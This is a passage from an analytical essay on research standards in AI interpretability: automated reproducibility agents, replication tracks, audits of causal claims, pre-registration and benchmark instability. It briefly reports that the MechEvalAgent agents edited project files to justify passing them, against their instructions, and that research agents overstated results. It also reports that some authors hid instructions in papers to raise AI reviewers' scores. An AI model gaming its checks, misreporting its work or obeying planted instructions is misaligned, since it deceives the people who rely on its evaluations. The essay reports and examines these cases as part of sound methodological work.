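Moshkovitz and colleagues reject the objection that theory can wait because deep learning itself advanced through trial and error. They argue that deep learning researchers could see their models getting more accurate, whereas researchers who invent explanation methods have no such signal.

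### AI agents that rerun the code

Reviewers who read only the paper can't tell whether the code does what the paper says. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that also run the code. The agents work through a list of yes-or-no checks in three areas:

- **Coherence:** do the plan, the code, the results and the conclusions agree?
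- **Reproducibility:** does the code run, and does a new run give the same results? The agent that repeats the experiment can't see the original report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent then compares the two sets of results.
- **Generalisability:** does the finding hold for a new model or new data? The agent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable case.

Bai and colleagues tested the system on 30 research projects. In ten of them, an AI agent had tried to replicate a known finding, such as the indirect object circuit. In another ten, an agent had explored an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories from human researchers. Three of the paper's authors also evaluated the projects with the same checks, one person per project.

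More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The human evaluators found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 others.

Some of the extra problems were serious. One research agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples, and the new run gave 0.72. In a replication of the indirect object study, the report said that the results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. A human team's repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments in its paper. But only a human noticed that a neuron's effect, reported as an average across several language tasks, came from a translation task alone.

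The count of 51 probably overstates what the humans missed. Some disagreements were about how to interpret a check, such as whether copying a block of code to run it on new inputs counts as redundant. The team also ran the agents three times and recorded a failure if any run failed, while each human judged once. If each run independently had a 10% chance of wrongly failing a check, at least one of the three would do so 27% of the time. The human evaluators rated the agents' assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they had helped to write the paper.

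The 90% figure is weak evidence about published papers. AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects, and the ten human repositories are a small, non-random sample. A project counted toward the figure if it failed a single check, and research agents' code often crashed early on and then worked after the agent fixed it. Missing code also prevents others from checking a result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

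When the agents could read everything but not run the code, or could read only the report, their agreement with the humans fell from over 80% to about 45% on average. They also failed too many projects, so running the code sometimes resolved doubts about a project.

Rerunning the code might have exposed the findings that Stander and colleagues couldn't replicate, but it wouldn't have settled the permutation dispute, because the rest of the evidence would still have fitted both accounts.

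The agents also need supervision. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify passing it, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its file access and tracked every change, but they report that it still sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly.

### Places to publish replications

Researchers get little credit for repeating someone else's experiment, because conferences reward new methods and better scores. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has tried to change this since 2018, and in 2026 it became an official track at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes a careful failure to reproduce a result as "a genuine contribution to the literature". The track is also open to studies that use AI to replicate papers.

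Authors must first get their study accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which handles the reviewing, and a committee then checks that it suits the track. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, authors present the work at the conference, but it doesn't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. The call covers claims published in leading machine learning conferences and journals since 2025. That excludes the 2022 indirect object study and both original permutation papers, as well as influential work that appeared only as blog posts, such as Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs.

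Second Look Research, which publishes open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies, can fill some of that gap. It ran a fellowship for this work in the summer of 2026 and says many of its most interesting results came from repeating older experiments on newer models. Using newer models is a good way to check whether a general claim still holds, but not to test a claim about particular attention heads in GPT-2 small.

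### Costs and perfunctory compliance

Human evaluators in the MechEvalAgent study spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, and often more than three on repositories written by people. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, and checking each one once at that rate would take about 47,000 hours. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour to check an AI agent's project and about an hour to check a person's. Bai and colleagues therefore want agents to check the code while people judge a study's novelty and scope.

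Authors would still have to prepare the code, data and instructions, and small groups have the least time for this. User studies and large sets of random networks require even more resources. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and that the community should remove any it can't justify. If a team can't run a test for technical reasons, auditors would record more uncertainty about its claim instead of rejecting the study. This is a fair compromise, though the added uncertainty would still count against a team that couldn't afford the computing.

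Lan and colleagues also respond to the objection that the field is too young for standards or changes too fast. They expect activation patching and steering to outlast particular tools, as good programming habits have, and think the field would be harder to organise later. Their argument is more convincing for specific advice, such as measuring the gap between two labels, than for a general definition of a good explanation.

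The harder problem is that authors can comply perfunctorily, writing a sentence for every item on a checklist just as they could paste standard assumptions into Lin and Liu's disclosure protocol. Code that has to run is harder to fake than a sentence, but automated reviewers create new ways to cheat. Bai and colleagues note that some authors have already hidden instructions in their papers to get higher scores from AI reviewers. Bai and colleagues also say that their own checks identify specific problems to fix, but that passing them doesn't guarantee good research.

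None of these proposals gives anyone new power to reject a paper. The NeurIPS track is voluntary, and the platform that Lan and colleagues propose would only advise official reviewers. Lan and colleagues list enforcement as an unsolved problem, and the platform had no users when they published the proposal.

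## Whether published practice has changed

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether interpretability papers have changed since the proposals. The proposals themselves show only what some researchers want. Measuring a change would require coding comparable papers from before and after the proposals by the same rules.

A team that graded old and new papers by different methods could find a large improvement where there was none. Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot in which language models graded 186 claims. It covers papers from 2021 to 2026 but gives no results by year. When seven models graded the same claims from the same instructions, the share they judged too strongly worded ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 53.5% in a supervised interactive session and 41.9% with a fixed prompt.

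The overall rate of overstated claims also depends on the mix of papers. In an average circuit-discovery paper, 64% of the claims were overstated, compared with 35% in an average applied paper. If the field moved from 80% circuit-discovery papers and 20% applied papers to the reverse, the overall rate would fall from 58% to 41% even if no author wrote more carefully.

A good study would also need about 80 papers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from, say, 20% to 40% in the share of papers with a computational null.

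Measuring whether published practice has changed is quite feasible. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) used a language model to classify 2,009 papers on the interpretability of language-processing models, most of a decade's output, by the kind of method each used and whether that method was causal. It recorded nothing about nulls, baselines or error bars. Adding questions about these would be cheap, since all the automated grading in the pilot by Joshi and colleagues cost about $139.

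### Lin and Liu's audits

Lin and Liu, who want papers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, provide the closest thing to a count for mechanistic interpretability. One coder assessed ten papers, including the indirect object study, on four questions. Two coders then answered the same questions for 30 papers without seeing each other's answers.

| Question | 10 papers, one coder | 30 papers, two coders | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
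|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, 8 implicitly | 18–22 implicitly | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all | 0 in a dedicated section | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it test whether its claim could be false? | 0 fully, 3 partly, 7 not at all | – | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a validation score take the place of the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 19–26 yes | 77% | 0.43 |

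A paper counted as "yes" on the last question if it used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions that would justify doing so. The count is 19 if the more lenient label is used wherever the coders disagreed, and 26 under the more permissive rule.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the second question, coders who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 42% of the time, so the actual agreement of 57% is poor. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.14 for that question and between 0.40 and 0.57 for the others. The coders mostly disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counts as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. That is plausible, but an unclear coding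 rule would also cause this disagreement.

Two further checks had mixed results. One author recoded 20 of the 30 papers without looking at the earlier labels, and found no dedicated sections and 16 cases of substitution. The new labels matched the lenient ones on 80% of papers for disclosure and 65% for substitution. But when a second coder went through all 30 records, they agreed with the lenient labels on disclosure barely more than expected by chance (kappa 0.08).

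The main weakness is that the coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year. They would almost certainly have missed any section on identification assumptions, because it would be in the main text. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they coded only the most visible layer of each paper, yet they still call the absence of dedicated sections their robust finding. The count of 19 to 26 has the same problem, because authors may offer a faithfulness score in the abstract and discuss its assumptions only in the main text.

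The audit of ten papers is better evidence on this point because its coder also searched the main texts. But Lin and Liu chose the ten deliberately, and some of the coding looks harsh. For example, the coder marked the indirect object study "no" for testing whether its claim could be false. Yet the study's team had searched for the sets of heads whose removal would most undermine the claim that the circuit was complete, and reported that the circuit failed this test.

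The audit also provides little evidence about whether practice has changed. Lin and Liu date five of the ten papers to 2023 and five to 2024, and the indirect object study first appeared in 2022. Most of the reform proposals came later, so the audit gives a rough picture of practice before them. Someone could now apply the same questions to the full text of papers from 2026 for comparison.

Among the 30 papers, all six on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) used a score in place of assumptions, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching made its users more careful. The patching group could also look better because it contains more critiques of methods, even if ordinary users of patching changed nothing. In the smaller audit, the only two papers that clearly separated scores from assumptions were critiques of this kind.

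### Counts from neighbouring research

In their ICML position paper *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 on models of DNA and proteins. Of these, 86% used a single interpretability method, and nearly half checked its output by eye. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested an explanation in a laboratory. Most papers showed one to three cases in which the explanation matched known biology, usually without reporting how many other cases the researchers had looked at.

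A language model extracted these facts, and one of the authors agreed with it on 98% of the items in 100 randomly chosen papers. The choice of papers is a bigger worry. The team searched abstracts for terms that included "attention mechanism", which often describes how a model is built rather than how it is explained, and kept all 3,575 papers the search returned. By contrast, a keyword search in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* returned 14,676 papers, and filtering for relevance removed 86%. If many of the genomics papers never set out to explain a model, the survey overstates how poorly the explanations in the others were tested.

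Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment to show why relying on one method is risky. They trained three genomic models to predict where five proteins attach to DNA, then used five methods to score how much each position in the DNA had mattered to the predictions. The rank correlation between two methods' scores averaged at most 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings. For two of the proteins, the highlighted regions almost never overlapped the true binding sites. Every method did reasonably well for one protein with a long, clear binding pattern, so it would be easy to find a favourable example to show in a paper.

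The methods disagree slightly less than Zhou and colleagues say. The top 20 positions from the two most similar methods had a Jaccard index of 0.494, which they describe as agreement on fewer than half of the positions, but two sets of 20 with that index share about 13.

Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, started from 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a method, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, included a human study. The total includes papers that didn't need one, such as circuit papers that make no claim about users. But the figure is still very low for research that is often presented as a way to help people understand AI.

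Neither survey compares earlier papers with later ones, and both mostly concern explanations for users or biologists rather than mechanisms. Bai and colleagues found high failure rates with their automated reviewer, but AI agents had produced most of the projects, so those rates don't show whether published practice has changed.

### Who pre-registers

Nobody seems to have counted pre-registered interpretability papers the way van Miltenburg and colleagues counted them for language research in 2021, so the evidence consists of examples. These show that some researchers pre-register, but not what share do.

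Most of the examples are preprints from 2026, and many have a single author, including those by Richards, Xun and Chen. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* appeared at a workshop. Pre-registered interpretability papers are hard to find in the main programmes of large conferences.

The quality of the records varies. Richards published the registration, its one revision and the measurements, with the full version history. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a comparison of how different models represent the same things, lists every registered prediction with its outcome, including the failures, but its public repository omits ten of the frozen files for now. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), on small language models, registered four hypotheses after a pilot. The first predicts an effect in every training condition, and the fourth adds little because it predicts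 only that no condition will show the opposite effect.

At least one company laboratory, the interpretability specialist Goodfire, has pre-registered a study. Mayner describes the result in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, which concerns a technique that splits a network's weights into small pieces and then groups the pieces into mechanisms. Mayner predicted that grouping the pieces by the gradients of the network's output would work better than grouping them by which are active together. On 20 small networks with known groupings, the simpler activity-based method scored 0.99 and the gradient-based method scored −0.01, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A shuffled null did about as well as the gradient-based method. Under the plan, this outcome would refute the hypothesis, and Mayner reported it as a refutation.

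The planned follow-up on a larger language model required test passages from documents that the earlier steps hadn't used, but the dataset didn't record which document each passage came from. Mayner therefore reported no verdict on the original question and committed a new protocol for an amended question before computing any test results. This is an appropriate way to handle a deviation, and a fair example of the extra work involved.

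Small studies may be easier to register. One person working with a public model can write down a prediction and test it the same week. A large team studying a new model may spend months working out what to ask, as Lindsey's group at Anthropic did with its question about the Assistant, but it could still register its final test.

### Baselines, benchmarks and statistics in recent work

Baseline comparisons have probably spread more widely than pre-registration. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison in which an ordinary linear probe beat the team's own SAEs, and the result led the team to move people off SAE research. This is stronger evidence of changed practice than a recommendation would be.

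Anthropic's study of natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text, is a more recent case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the new tool found the root cause more often than the baselines did. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the 2025 study in which SAE probes performed worse than ordinary probes, is one of the paper's three joint first authors.

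Nobody can check directly whether a model believes it is being tested, so the team also tested two predictions. If the translations detect this belief, they should mention it more often in test transcripts than in real conversations, and less often when someone rewrites a test to look more realistic. Both predictions held. The paper also reports failures. Some translations contain false statements about the text the model was reading, and in one experiment, editing a translation to change the model's planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

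Lin and Liu included two earlier Anthropic papers, from 2023 and 2024, in their audit and gave both a "no" for testing whether their claims could be false. The 2026 paper would probably do better on that question. This is weak evidence of a trend, because there are only three papers, the earlier two are about SAEs and the new one is about a different method, and anyone grading the new one would know when it was written. Judging the large laboratories fairly would take a sample of papers from each, including OpenAI, with the dates hidden from the coders.

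For benchmarks, too, the available evidence is a list of users. Entrants in the 2025 competition based on MIB reported MIB scores, as did several 2026 papers that introduce new methods, including those by Arora and colleagues and Vaidyanathan and colleagues. Later work also uses the SAEs and tests from SAEBench. Some developers of new circuit-finding methods therefore use a common benchmark, but there is no count of the methods that could have reported these scores and didn't. Researchers who use an existing method to study a model have less reason to report a benchmark score.

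Better statistics are easiest to find where someone has already trained many similar models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in nine versions of each of four Pythia models. The versions of each model differed only in their random seed, and he measured them at 16 points in training. The heads appeared at a similar time in every version, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but often in different layers. A study of one version could have reported the layer precisely and been wrong about another version. Trott measured where the heads attend, and says he didn't test what they contribute to the model's predictions.

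This analysis takes so little computing power that Trott ran it on a laptop. But it is hard to repeat on most models, because developers release only one trained version and outsiders can't afford to train eight more.

### What conferences and workshops ask for

Written rules have changed more visibly than papers. The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop announced in *MI Workshop at NeurIPS 2025 Submission Deadline Tomorrow* (2025) that they would reject work that plays down or omits significant limitations. They also promised to evaluate papers for reproducibility, and invited replications, critiques and inconclusive studies. The announcement of the next workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), welcomes evaluations and work on theoretical foundations, and refers authors to a separate call for details.

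The call for papers from BlackboxNLP (2026), a workshop on interpreting language models, is closer to the reformers' demands. Its organisers cite the finding that popular methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They have created a special track for papers of up to six pages that reproduce established results, and they encourage authors to add "random baselines" (computational nulls), effect sizes, and tests on other datasets and models. They acknowledge that such incremental work is normally hard to publish.

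These requests apply only to the special track, so someone who submits a new circuit to the main part of the workshop doesn't have to include a null. The reproducibility track at NeurIPS is likewise for people who choose to write a replication. Both tracks reward researchers for checking other people's work, which may help more than another requirement would, but neither requires the original authors to change what they do. None of these announcements includes a request for pre-registration or a stated falsification criterion.

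Requiring a checklist in every paper can have little effect on practice. Many conference papers end with one, and a standard question is whether the authors report error bars or other information about statistical significance. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an interpretability paper, the answer begins "All error bars are much smaller than effect size" and adds that all effects are statistically significant. Under the instructions printed below the answer, authors should state what the error bars capture, such as different random seeds or different data, and how they calculated them. The answer includes neither. A survey that counted completed checklists would still record full compliance, so anyone measuring whether practice has changed would have to read the experiments.

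### From changed papers to reliable findings

Even if a good survey found more error bars, nulls and benchmark scores in papers from 2026, those papers' findings might be no more reliable, because standard benchmark scores can be unstable.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this for SAEs in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. Researchers often compare types of SAE by the scores that automatic descriptions of their features receive. The team kept the SAE fixed and varied four other things:

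- the collection of texts
- the random selection of example texts
- the model that wrote the descriptions
- the wording of the descriptions

Together, these choices explained more of the variation in all four scores than the type of SAE did, on both models tested. For one score on Pythia-160M, the random selection of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

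Average scores hid how much the rankings of individual features varied. One score's average stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, from general web pages to computer code. But for three of the four scores, the ten best features from one random selection of examples overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. A researcher who picked the top features for closer study would have picked different ones if the random selection had been different.

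Another possible explanation for the small effect of SAE type is that the three types tested are about equally interpretable, in which case their scores should be similar. The instability of individual features is harder to explain away.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that papers report the texts, the sampling method, the number of random selections, the describing model and at least one measure of stability. In their review of how researchers evaluate SAEs, they don't count how many papers already do this.

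Replication is a more direct measure of reliability. Joshi and colleagues looked for evidence that other researchers had replicated the findings in the 50 papers they studied, but the part of their analysis code that relates replication to wording is switched off. A proper comparison would use the same procedure to try to replicate findings from before and after the proposals, then compare how often the attempts succeed. The NeurIPS track covers only claims published since 2025, so it can't supply the earlier findings. BlackboxNLP's special track could, because its call sets no such limit.
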